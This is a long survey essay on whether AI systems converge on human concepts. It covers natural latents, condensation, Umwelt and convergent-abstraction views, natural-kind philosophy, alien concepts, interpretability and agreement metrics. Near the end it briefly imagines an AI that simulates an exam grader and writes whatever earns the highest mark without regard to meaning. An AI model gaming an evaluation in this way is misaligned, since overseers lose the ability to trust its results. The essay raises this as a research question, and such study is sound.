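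Some of the review's other criticisms are now weaker. It objected that Wentworth's early theorems concerned infinitely distant parts of the world, whereas people care about things like the rotation of a gear a few feet away. The 2025 theorem needs only two parts and gives a definite error. However, it does not address the objection that the theory fails to show that the summaries are small. The review also criticized the lack of major experiments. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that only one to ten full-time-equivalent people work on the subject.

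A natural latent is a single block of information that the theorem does not divide into concepts, which may be the most important gap for shared concepts. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, so both belong to the natural latent between patches. A gear with a speed of 10 and a temperature of 300 can also be described by the product of the two, 3,000, and their ratio, 30. The speed and temperature can be recovered from the product and ratio, so the two descriptions are equivalent under the theorem. A mind that thought in products and ratios, rather than speeds and temperatures, would have concepts unfamiliar to people.

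### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation gives a partial account of how to divide information into concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks aim to carry as few pages as possible.

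Suppose that questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics each require 100 pages, and that 30 of these, on differential equations, are the same for both. The clerk would have to carry:

| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| two separate notebooks | 100 pages | 100 pages | 200 pages |
| one combined notebook | 170 pages | 170 pages | 170 pages |
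| a third notebook for the shared 30 pages | 100 pages | 100 pages | 170 pages |

The third notebook gives the best result in every column. In the mathematical version, notebooks are latent variables and pages are bits. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. For questions about individual flips of a biased coin, the notebook with every tag would hold the coin's bias.

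Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the answers to the same questions almost perfectly, their latent variables must approximately correspond. This result is stronger than the one about natural latents because it covers a whole system of concepts, from general to specific. But it still treats information with the same tags as one latent, so it would not separate the gear's speed from its temperature if both were relevant to the same questions.

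Two learners' concepts need not correspond one-to-one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One learner might summarize the path by recording its height at moments 50, 25 and 75, and another by recording it at moments 40, 20 and 70. Each could estimate any of the other's numbers from a few of its own, but no number in one summary would match a number in the other. Eisenstat expects one-to-one matches when the latent variables bear on clearly different sets of observations.

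Researchers do not know how often the theorem applies to the things people talk about. Some data have no near-perfect condensation, and Eisenstat suspects that the colours at different points in a visual scene often lack the kind of condensation he has studied most. He has an example involving the biases of dice but would like less artificial ones. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. It also assumes that both learners want to answer the same questions, so an AI with other interests might condense the same world differently from people.

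### One set of concepts or several useful ones

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however much it sees. Another example in the essay is a game on a board of 36 black or white squares. A player who scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will find "top half" a useful category, while one who scores for a white rim and a black middle will need "rim" and "middle". A player with plenty of memory might need no categories, because it could store a separate rule for every square.

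If minds must have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they share concepts, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike. In a comment under the essay, Wentworth accepts that minds need similar surroundings but argues that sufficiently capable minds don't need similar senses, limits or goals. People cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light, yet they formed concepts of both as their capabilities grew. Goals and limits can also differ, provided they call for general-purpose abilities. Wentworth would count the hypothesis as false if such minds did not converge. A mind could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

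This reply works best where the world contains redundant information. The squares on the game board start in a random arrangement, so knowing one region doesn't help predict another, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarize. The players' categories come entirely from the scoring. The game therefore shows that goals can create useful concepts that are not natural latents, though it doesn't refute the claim that minds find natural latents where they exist. Some human concepts may also be of this kind. Such dependence on senses and tasks is central to the convergent abstraction hypothesis's explanation of why minds agree.

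Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but no two people have concepts of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. On this view, a mind's goals affect which abstractions it picks from the set but not which ones the set contains.

A discrete set of natural abstractions can still contain rival ways of dividing the same things. Wentworth illustrates discreteness with data points in six clusters, arranged in two rows of three. He expects different methods to find the six clusters, the two rows or the three columns, rather than a continuum of options in between. Rows and columns are both coarser than the six clusters, but they divide the data differently, because no merging of columns produces a row. One AI could therefore group the data by row and another by column without either using an unnatural abstraction.

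People may also use different concepts for the same task, even though they all have human brains. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding maps drawn from above.

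Another commenter separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that useful abstractions exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that each subject has only one natural set of them. The success of science supports the first, but competing schools within a science count against the second. The commenter accepts only the first but remains optimistic, because an AI that learned a wide enough range of useful abstractions would probably learn the human ones among them. Researchers would then need a way to check which of the AI's abstractions correspond to human concepts.

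## The view that agreement reflects shared data and shared pressures

A third view holds that AI models agree with one another only because they were trained on similar data, with similar kinds of input and for similar purposes, and that they would agree less if those conditions changed. People share many of these conditions, so this view can explain why models resemble people without assuming that either represents the world in the one correct way.

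People and AI models can agree because they share a limit, as in colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. A prism separates the mixture, but human eyes have only three types of colour receptor, and both lights affect them in the same way. People with normal colour vision therefore treat the two lights as one colour. An image model trained on photographs will usually do so too, because a digital photograph stores three numbers per pixel, chosen to suit those receptors.

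### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the slice of the world that an animal can sense and has reason to care about. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, goals, energy supply and what its body can do, while a neural network's depends on its architecture, training data and training objective.

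On this hypothesis, systems have no single best representation to converge on, because each must trade some advantages for others. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of the visual field, and processing the whole field that sharply would take a brain about ten times larger. A prey animal may gain more from noticing a blurred shape quickly than from seeing it clearly. Similarly, a network trained to tell dog breeds apart uses different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has the better model of the world.

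The hypothesis predicts partial agreement, in which some systems share some representations. Two people may agree on broad distinctions, such as faces versus other objects, and differ on finer ones, while a fly shares less with either of them. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal. But they explain such cases by overlap between Umwelts and expect them to be much less common than the Platonic hypothesis implies.

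The two hypotheses also differ on what disagreement means. If all good systems approach one representation, a system that departs from it has failed in some way. Bosch and colleagues take the Platonic view to imply that each system fails in its own way, so the departures should look like noise. If Umwelts determine representations, systems under similar constraints should depart in similar ways.

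Bosch and colleagues find patterned differences at three levels:

- **Between species.** Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a star compass. Species that are closer on the evolutionary tree also have more similar patterns of brain connectivity.
- **Between people.** Susceptibility to some visual illusions varies by culture. Learning to read, or playing a lot of Pokémon in childhood, can give rise to brain regions that specialise in the new material.
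- **Between people and networks.** Most conventionally trained image models rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Models' agreement with brain data also rarely reaches the level at which people agree with one another, so the models miss something that people share.

The evidence from networks bears most directly on AI. Many models rely more on texture than human vision does, and the Umwelt hypothesis predicts such a shared difference while the noise account does not. The evidence from animals is weaker. Huh and colleagues' claim is about systems that learn from a great deal of data and perform many tasks, which moths do not. A star compass is also closer to a sense than to a concept, and, as Wentworth points out, people have concepts of things they cannot sense. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that vary only in their random starting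 points. These fit the noise account better, since the networks have the same data, design and purpose.

More generally, the hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact. Its proponents can attribute any agreement between two systems to shared constraints and any disagreement to some difference in constraints. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to say in advance which constraints matter and how similar they are across the systems.

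Bosch and colleagues argue that today's models agree so well partly because nearly all the models in these studies share a human-centred Umwelt. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures, some of which borrow from the human visual system. Ramidi and Scharp add that image compression discards detail people tend not to notice, photographers usually shoot from eye level, and audio recorders sample sound at rates that suit human ears.

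*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) reports evidence that language models' representations are so similar that a simple rotation and scaling relates one model's to another's. But language models learn from much the same kind of human writing, so the Umwelt hypothesis also predicts close agreement between them. The finding would favour the Platonic hypothesis only if the models' data and purposes had differed a great deal.

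The answer matters in practice to neuroscientists, who compare networks with brains partly to learn which ingredients make a network brain-like. If every good network ended up with the same representations, they would learn little from the comparison. Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that exact convergence in the brain would drastically change how researchers approach the field. Mineault treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge. Bosch and colleagues want researchers to map which models cluster with people, which cluster with mice, and how far the two clusters overlap.

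### Convergent abstractions

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, takes a similar position in *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, published in May 2026. Kulveit compares learning with convergent evolution, in which unrelated organisms develop similar features. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy.

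Such convergence depends on what the organisms started with. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once. Octopuses and squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks. By analogy, Kulveit expects learners to form the same abstractions when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have few workable solutions.

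Some of these pressures apply to every learner. Computation always uses energy, so there is always a reason to compress information. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner that treats the apple as one object often needs only its position and momentum. Kulveit therefore expects almost any system that models the physical world to represent bodies in space.

Other conditions are less widely shared. Kulveit imagines aliens landing on Earth and asks which concepts they would have in common with people:

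| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they should also share |
|---|---|
| the same physics | arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes |
| a similar size, pace of life and way of acting | solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, markets |
| study of Earth, or training on human data | apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

A learner's senses also affect which abstractions it forms. A learner that relies on sonar will form some abstractions that a learner relying on sight will not. Design matters too. Image classifiers can agree with people about ordinary photographs but go badly wrong on almost imperceptibly altered ones, and Kulveit cites a design that makes their errors more like human errors.

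Kulveit and Wentworth would both expect aliens to discover temperature, but they differ on what agreement among learners shows. Wentworth locates the shared abstraction mostly in the world, while Kulveit treats the agreement as a fact about learners under shared pressures. Natural latents are one cause of the agreement, but they don't determine which abstractions a given learner will use, or whether it would still use them if its design or purpose changed. Most of the evidence for natural abstraction therefore also fits Kulveit's weaker claim, and evidence that similar learners agree does not establish Wentworth's stronger one.

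One commenter on the essay replies that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If convergence required learners to share more than that, the commenter says, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it worth caring about. The commenter also complains that Kulveit never clearly explains how an abstraction shared by similar learners could fail to be a feature of the world.

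The two yellows are one such case, because people and cameras treat the lights as the same although nothing in the lights themselves groups them together. The shark's shape is different, because it suits fast swimmers and water resists every moving body according to the same laws. The convergence of sharks and dolphins on that shape is therefore evidence about water as well as about animals. When a shared pressure is itself a feature of the world, the two hypotheses hardly differ.

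The reply from universal pressures is incomplete. The need to compress ensures that learners will leave things out, but what they can leave out depends on what they have to predict. Another commenter contrasts chess with *Age of Empires*, a strategy game that players can break down in many ways and that resembles the real world more than chess does. The commenter expects AIs trained on chess to share a good deal, but expects learning in *Age of Empires* to depend much more on the path each learner happened to take.

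### Whether the world fixes one best carving

An old philosophical question underlies this dispute. Realists about kinds hold that the world has its own divisions and that good concepts follow them, while pragmatists judge concepts by their usefulness.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what makes a division good. In Ramidi and Scharp's version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the emeralds they find after 2050 to be green. "Grue" is the more complicated word only for someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours, and someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need the complicated definition for "green".

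David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people start with. Things that share a perfectly natural property, such as a certain mass or electric charge, are really alike. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This gives one best way to classify things at the level of fundamental physics, but it offers little support for everyday concepts. Ramidi and Scharp point out that many ordinary words might need definitions as awkward as that of "grue" in fundamental terms.

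Richard Boyd's account suits everyday concepts better. *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (Boyd 1999) treats kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Salmon share a body plan, a diet and a way of breeding because they inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is essential, but someone who observes several of them can predict the rest. Finding such clusters therefore helps any learner make predictions, and in this respect Boyd's kinds closely resemble natural latents.

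In *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa*, John Dupré (1981) agreed that such groupings are real but denied that there is one correct set of them. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, though cooks and florists don't call them lilies. Dupré held that neither side is wrong, because organisms resemble one another in many ways and which resemblances matter depends on the purpose of the grouping.

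The word "fish" illustrates the disagreement well. Consider a shark, a salmon, a lungfish, a dolphin and a cow:

| Question | Groups that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which animals are most closely related? | lungfish, dolphin and cow; salmon; shark |
| Which have gills? | shark, salmon and lungfish; dolphin and cow |
| Which live in water? | shark, salmon, lungfish and dolphin; cow |

Most people are surprised that the first row groups the lungfish with the cow. The lungfish shares a more recent ancestor with the cow than with the salmon, so no complete branch of the evolutionary tree contains all fish and only fish. The everyday word "fish" follows the second row. The rows differ in where they draw boundaries as well as in how fine their groups are, since merging whole groups from the first row can never separate the lungfish from the cow.

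The three rows reflect real causes: common descent, a way of breathing, and life in water. Boyd's account can therefore accept all three, which brings it closer to Dupré's than the labels "realist" and "pluralist" suggest. Both accounts also exclude arbitrary groupings, such as animals whose English names begin with "s".

A capable AI could learn all three groupings, as a biologist does, but its similarity structure would still have to give the lungfish one position. A model that gave most weight to descent would place the lungfish nearer the cow, while one that gave most weight to gills would place it nearer the salmon. The two models would score poorly on agreement even if each held enough information to recover all three groupings. Under pluralism, then, a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the human concept. Two systems may also score highly only because they give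 the same weight to the same purposes.

Physicists face a related choice, called coarse-graining, when they decide which differences between microscopic states to ignore. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with one isotope of neon on the left and another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, two physicists can both be right about the change in entropy and still disagree, because entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a description, and they may count different differences. A physicist who treats all neon atoms alike will record no change. One who distinguishes the isotopes will record a rise of one bit per atom, since each atom was confined to half the box and can now be anywhere in it.

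Pluralists can use this example to argue that even entropy depends partly on the observer. But the two physicists' descriptions differ only in their level of detail, and the second physicist can recover the first's description by ignoring the isotopes. If human concepts were all coarse versions of finer ones, a more capable AI could recover them in the same way. The fish case is a bigger problem for inferring that AIs that converge with each other also converge with human concepts, because a finer version of one scheme need not contain the other.

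### What agreement scores can establish about reality

Three papers from 2026 argue that agreement between models cannot show that they have captured the structure of reality.

Landau and Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about minds. Suppose that pictures of dogs and pictures of horses in fog produce the same internal state in two models. The models agree perfectly, but the state could represent dogs, in which case both models make the same mistake, or it could represent "dog, or horse in fog", in which case neither makes a mistake. A score that records only which inputs go together would be the same in either case.

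Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie a state's content to its function. Older versions derive functions from evolutionary history, which neural networks lack, but in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, learning from feedback can also supply them. Researchers would then have to trace how the rest of a network uses a state and determine whether that use explains the network's successes and failures. Landau and Keren do not dispute the more modest claim that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

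*Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis does not require ideal objects behind the data. That mathematics compares similarities between inputs, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a table of how often things occur together. The paper proposes a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which members of a category, such as games, need not share a single feature, only overlapping resemblances. On this reading, human practice connects pictures with words, under physical constraints. The shared structure is a snapshot of that practice at one time, and the endpoint changes when people change what they do. For example, a language model trained on text from 1980 would place "cloud" near "rain", while one trained on recent text would also place it near "server".

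Ramidi and Scharp object that models share structure even where there is nothing in the world to represent. The English word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for dragon sits near the Portuguese words for serpent and monster, though there are no dragons. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things seem to people. If someone warms one hand, cools the other and then puts both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

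Their own explanation is that human experience is a common cause. People encounter dogs and leads together, so they photograph and write about them together, and models of images and text pick up the same pattern. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could fairly answer that dragon stories are part of reality too, but would then be conceding that some of what models share reflects facts about people.

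These criticisms count against inferring the structure of reality from agreement among models. They count much less against the claim that today's models share human concepts. Ramidi and Scharp's explanation gives a reason to expect shared concepts, since both the text and the images reflect human experience. It does not support the same expectation for a system that learns mainly from other sources. Ramidi and Scharp leave open whether the representations of an intelligence from another planet would match ours.

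### Predictions that set this view apart

If agreement depends on shared conditions, equally capable models should agree more when their data, types of input and tasks overlap more. Huh and colleagues expect differences in these conditions to matter less as models improve. Experiments that vary the training data can directly test whether agreement depends on shared data.

One result is already hard to reconcile with the conditional view. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarity structures of 162 vision models into components and looked for universal dimensions, components that recur across many models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data and size did not explain where these dimensions emerged. Bosch and colleagues' possible answer is that the models studied so far cover only a narrow range of conditions,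 but they need models from outside that range to support it.

The conditional view also predicts that capable systems will form several stable clusters. If researchers trained two large models separately on a bat's sonar and for a bat's tasks, the models should come to agree with each other on structure that neither shares with people, and more data of the same kind should not close the gap between the models and people. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the gap would close. Wentworth's view predicts the same for sufficiently general systems that live in our surroundings, so the best test between it and the conditional view would keep the surroundings fixed and vary only the senses and goals.

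Kulveit's layers suggest that as conditions grow less human, agreement should disappear first on concepts such as promises and money, then on tools and containers, and last, if at all, on solid objects and arithmetic.

A single model trained on nearly everything might contain many Umwelts at once. Bosch and colleagues predict that such a model would need a way to select what matters in a given situation, and that only parts of it would match any one kind of creature. Its overall agreement with people could then fall while one part still closely matched human representations, and researchers who compared only whole models would miss that part.

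## The view that capable systems move past human concepts

On a fourth view, capable AI systems may well come to agree with one another, but on concepts that people don't have. Someone who holds this view can accept that the world favours some groupings over others, and that learners under similar conditions find similar ones. But AI systems work under different conditions from people, and the difference may grow as the systems improve.

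### Concepts made for human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thinking to three limits. People have less than a million hours of experience to learn from, a brain of fixed size, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. They have to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from few examples, because any encounter could kill them, and they can pass on what they know only through speech, writing, pictures or demonstrations.

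Human concepts therefore have to be quick to learn, easy to teach and usable with little mental effort, while an AI's concepts need not be any of these. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths calculates would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud. Developers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

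The Rubik's cube shows how such limits produce categories. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and the method fits in a short booklet. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every position, but Griffiths describes the result as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. A machine that can look up the next move has no use for the category "one side complete", which helps people solve the cube. Griffiths thinks Go experts similarly find some AI moves alien because the moves slightly improve the expected result many steps later without serving any subgoal that a person would recognise.

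No AI could store a lookup table for the everyday world, so every real system has to simplify, but not necessarily in the same places. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) distinguishes a system's capability from its distance from human constraints, which include senses, ways of acting, energy, time scale and memory. Two systems can perform equally well under very different constraints. Today's large models are much more like one another in their constraints than like people, since they all learn from vast amounts of data and run on hardware that can copy them exactly. Their best ways of simplifying could therefore be similar to one another and very different from the human way.

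This argument is weaker where AI faces the same limits as humans. Griffiths mentions sciences with very little data, such as cosmology, and software that must adapt quickly to a new user. Language models also inherit many of the categories that people invented to talk to each other.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect future AI to use unfamiliar concepts: the world can be divided up in many ways, unfamiliar concepts may be more useful, and the world may be very different from how people picture it. If only the first reason holds, AI systems might differ from one another as much as they differ from people. They would converge on unfamiliar concepts only if the same unfamiliar concepts were better for all of them.

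According to the same essay, this is more likely in some fields than in others. Since ancient Greece, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics but kept more or less the same concept of a dog. The features people already use to identify dogs may be the best ones available, but a system trying to answer hard scientific questions would benefit from inventing new mathematics. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes concepts as splitting, merging and changing their boundaries under pressure to predict more. If human concepts are still changing in this way, there is no particular reason to expect a more capable learner to stop at the present ones.

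### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's idea of how concepts might change as models improve. It is Evan Hubinger's own interpretation of long discussions with Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. In the accompanying graph, interpretability starts high, then falls, rises and falls again as models get stronger.

The simplest models are easy to understand. In linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which shows how much it matters. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, and Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled approximations. Still stronger models can express the full concepts and become easier to understand. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Around human level, Olah expects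 models to become harder to understand again, as they move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

The curve combines a concept's sharpness with its familiarity to people, and the two can change separately. A muddled concept is hard to understand because it fits nothing well. An alien concept may fit the world perfectly and be hard to understand only because people have never needed it. More capacity would make muddled concepts sharper, but it could also produce alien ones.

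Olah's evidence in 2019 came from the middle of the curve, and the final fall in interpretability was a conjecture that only tests on stronger models could settle. Hubinger suspects that the fall depends on who interprets the model. If AI tools helped the human overseer, interpretability might level off or keep rising. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts the final fall for theoretical concepts but doubts it for everyday ones, so one model could be at different points on the curve for quarks and for dogs.

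### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, starts from the point that far more groupings fit a set of examples than the examples can rule out. Wentworth later applied the same kind of counting to words and inferred that people start from a short list of plausible groupings. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky stresses that an AI may start from a different list.

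Yudkowsky's essay responds to Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness, from smiles among other things, and then make it their goal. Suppose the training examples include smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars. Years later the AI encounters a molecule-sized smiley face. One concept that fits all the training examples counts it as a smile and another does not, so the examples alone don't determine which concept is right. People reject the molecule at once because it isn't what they wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that the boundary of "smile", as Hibbard meant it, depends on human values as well as on faces.

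This shows that an AI's concepts could differ from ours, but not that they will. Separately trained networks resemble one another too closely for their concepts to be a random selection from those that fit the data. Still, the networks' shared biases toward certain concepts could differ from human ones.

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that training on human writing does not teach a system to think as humans do. Words expose only the surface of human thought, he says, so a system that learns to imitate them must find its own way of producing them. The list describes AI, even GPT-3, as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Later findings count against such a broad claim. *Xeno-Interpretability* surveys studies that found human-like distinctions inside language models, including a direction associated with refusing requests and a circular arrangement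 of the days of the week that the model uses in its calculations. But the survey adds that many of these methods start from a human label and look for a match. Such searches are good at finding concepts people already have but could miss others.

Yudkowsky has since put the view more moderately, in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to overlap with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and the least for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, in which he includes human values. Another example is "easy to understand", which gets its meaning from human effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven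 kinds of method work on them.

Another commenter objects that facts about a thinker are still facts, so a person could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy. Wentworth, who expects most human concepts to translate into those of a strong AI, gives Yudkowsky's side of the disagreement a probability of about 10 to 20%.

### Refinement, cross-cutting and replacement

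"Moving past human concepts" could mean three different things:

- Refinement: the model differs from people only in grain, drawing finer distinctions within the human groups.
- Cross-cutting: the model differs in carving, so its groups mix things people keep apart.
- Replacement: the model no longer represents the human distinction at all.

In this example, eight plants are equally likely to appear. People class four as edible (carrot, parsnip, blueberry and raspberry) and four as poisonous (water hemlock, monkshood, deadly nightshade and baneberry). Before anyone identifies a plant, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its human class. The table shows how much of that uncertainty remains once someone knows which of a model's groups the plant belongs to.

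| Model's groups | Uncertainty left about the human class |
|---|---|
| carrot and parsnip; blueberry and raspberry; water hemlock and monkshood; deadly nightshade and baneberry | 0 bits |
| carrot, parsnip, water hemlock and monkshood; blueberry, raspberry, deadly nightshade and baneberry | 1 bit |

The first model refines the human scheme. Each of its pairs lies wholly inside one human class, so the pair settles the class. Someone who learned that carrots are edible could infer that parsnips are too, and four such labels, one for each pair, would rebuild the human scheme. The second model sorts plants by whether the notable part is a root or a berry. Each of its groups contains two edible and two poisonous plants, so the probabilities are ½ and ½ and the uncertainty is

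−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit.

Knowing a plant's group does not help someone decide what to eat. With partial cross-cutting, it helps somewhat. If each group held three plants of one class and one of the other, 0.81 bits of uncertainty about a plant's class would remain.

The second model may have replaced the human distinction or may use another one alongside it, and the 1 bit is compatible with both. The model might sort plants by root and berry when planning a harvest and record their toxicity elsewhere. The uncertainty given everything the model represents would then be 0 bits. If the model kept only the root and berry groups, perhaps because nothing it did ever depended on what people can eat, the uncertainty would stay at 1 bit and the human distinction would be gone.

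Refinement is the mildest case, and it also occurs between human languages. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English has one word for both, but English speakers can easily understand the difference.

Extra capacity alone can lead a system to form concepts that cut across human ones instead of refining them. Suppose six shades of grey run in equal steps from 1 to 6, and a learner wants each group to be as uniform as possible. With room for two groups, it should put 1, 2 and 3 together and 4, 5 and 6 together. With room for three, it should pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Shades 3 and 4 were in different groups and now share one, so the two-group scheme cannot be rebuilt from the three-group one, even though the shades and the purpose are the same. With room for six groups, one for each shade, the learner can recover the old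 boundary, which gives some reason to expect that systems with very large capacity will lose little.

### Whether people could learn the new concepts

None of these three cases requires a concept that people cannot learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that matter to a model's computation and cannot effectively be translated into human terms. A model could have alien concepts as well as every human concept.

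*Xeno-Interpretability* argues that models could make distinctions that people cannot express, because the possible properties of an idealised model's internal states outnumber the finite strings of symbols that humans can use to describe them. The argument shows less about real networks, because they store numbers to limited precision. Each of their distinctions therefore has a finite description, although it may be far too long to read. The paper leaves it as an open empirical question whether trained models use any distinctions that people cannot express. It also notes that researchers could locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and use it to change the model's behaviour without being able to say what it means.

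Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate the opposite conjecture, which they call Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a capable system if they had enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture resembles the principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true. They present it as something interpretability research has to assume.

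### Representing a concept and reasoning with it

The main reply to the fourth view is that a system that predicts people must represent human concepts, whatever else it represents, so a system that forecasts court rulings, for example, needs some concept of justice. A commenter under Wentworth's 2024 essay argues that human values should appear inside such a system as fairly explicit variables, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. This holds even for values people fail to live up to or struggle to put into words. Similarly, knowing the right answer helps someone predict students' mistakes in mathematics.

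Another commenter adds that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not read our books. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which takes time and equipment however fast it thinks. An AI that can follow a physics textbook can probably also work out what people want.

The reply works well against replacement, at least for systems that deal with people. It works much less well against cross-cutting, because a system can represent a concept without reasoning with it. A system represents the edible class if its internal state distinguishes edible plants from poisonous ones. It reasons with that class if the distinction guides its own conclusions and choices. A farm-management AI might keep track of what people eat in order to forecast sales, but use its own categories to decide what to plant, water and clear. It would correctly answer questions about which plants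 are edible, but its answers would reveal little about how it runs the farm.

Wentworth gives the extreme example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, and so in some sense contains their concepts, but the AI does not use those concepts to reason. If it had to take an exam, it could simulate the grader and write whatever earned the highest mark, without considering what the questions meant. Human concepts would be present only as patterns in the simulation, and anyone instructing the AI would have to specify the instruction in terms of fields.

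Wentworth does not expect a real AI to work like this. A system with limited resources needs shortcuts for predicting people, and human concepts are good ones. This reply is therefore weaker for AI with more resources, which is where the argument that AI will outgrow human concepts is strongest.

To find out which concepts a model reasons with, researchers have to change a representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The refusal direction passes this test. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes work in which removing it made a model refuse much less often and adding it made the model refuse more.

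## How much models agree, and at what grain

Four studies from 2026 re-examined the evidence that image models and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. All four used the data from the original 2024 experiments, about a thousand Wikipedia images with their captions, but they disagree about whether the models share whole similarity structures, lists of neighbours, or broad categories with little finer detail.

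### How unrelated models can score well

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues, describes two ways larger models can get higher agreement scores without being more alike.

One is width, the number of entries in each vector. Random vectors with very many entries are nearly at right angles to one another. In a wide enough model, an item may therefore be similar to itself and to almost nothing else, so the table of similarities has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Two tables like this match well on CKA even if the models have nothing in common. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the chance level. If someone pairs n items at random, the average CKA score is

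√(p_A × p_B) / (n − 1),

where p_A and p_B are the effective dimensions of the two models, roughly the number of directions over which each model spreads its items. With 1,024 items, two models with 100 effective dimensions score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 score about 0.39. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely escapes this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

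Depth can also inflate measured agreement. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores. Taking the maximum of more scores tends to give a higher result, just as the higher of two dice averages 4.5 and the highest of ten averages 5.8. Deeper models can therefore score higher even if their layers are no more similar.

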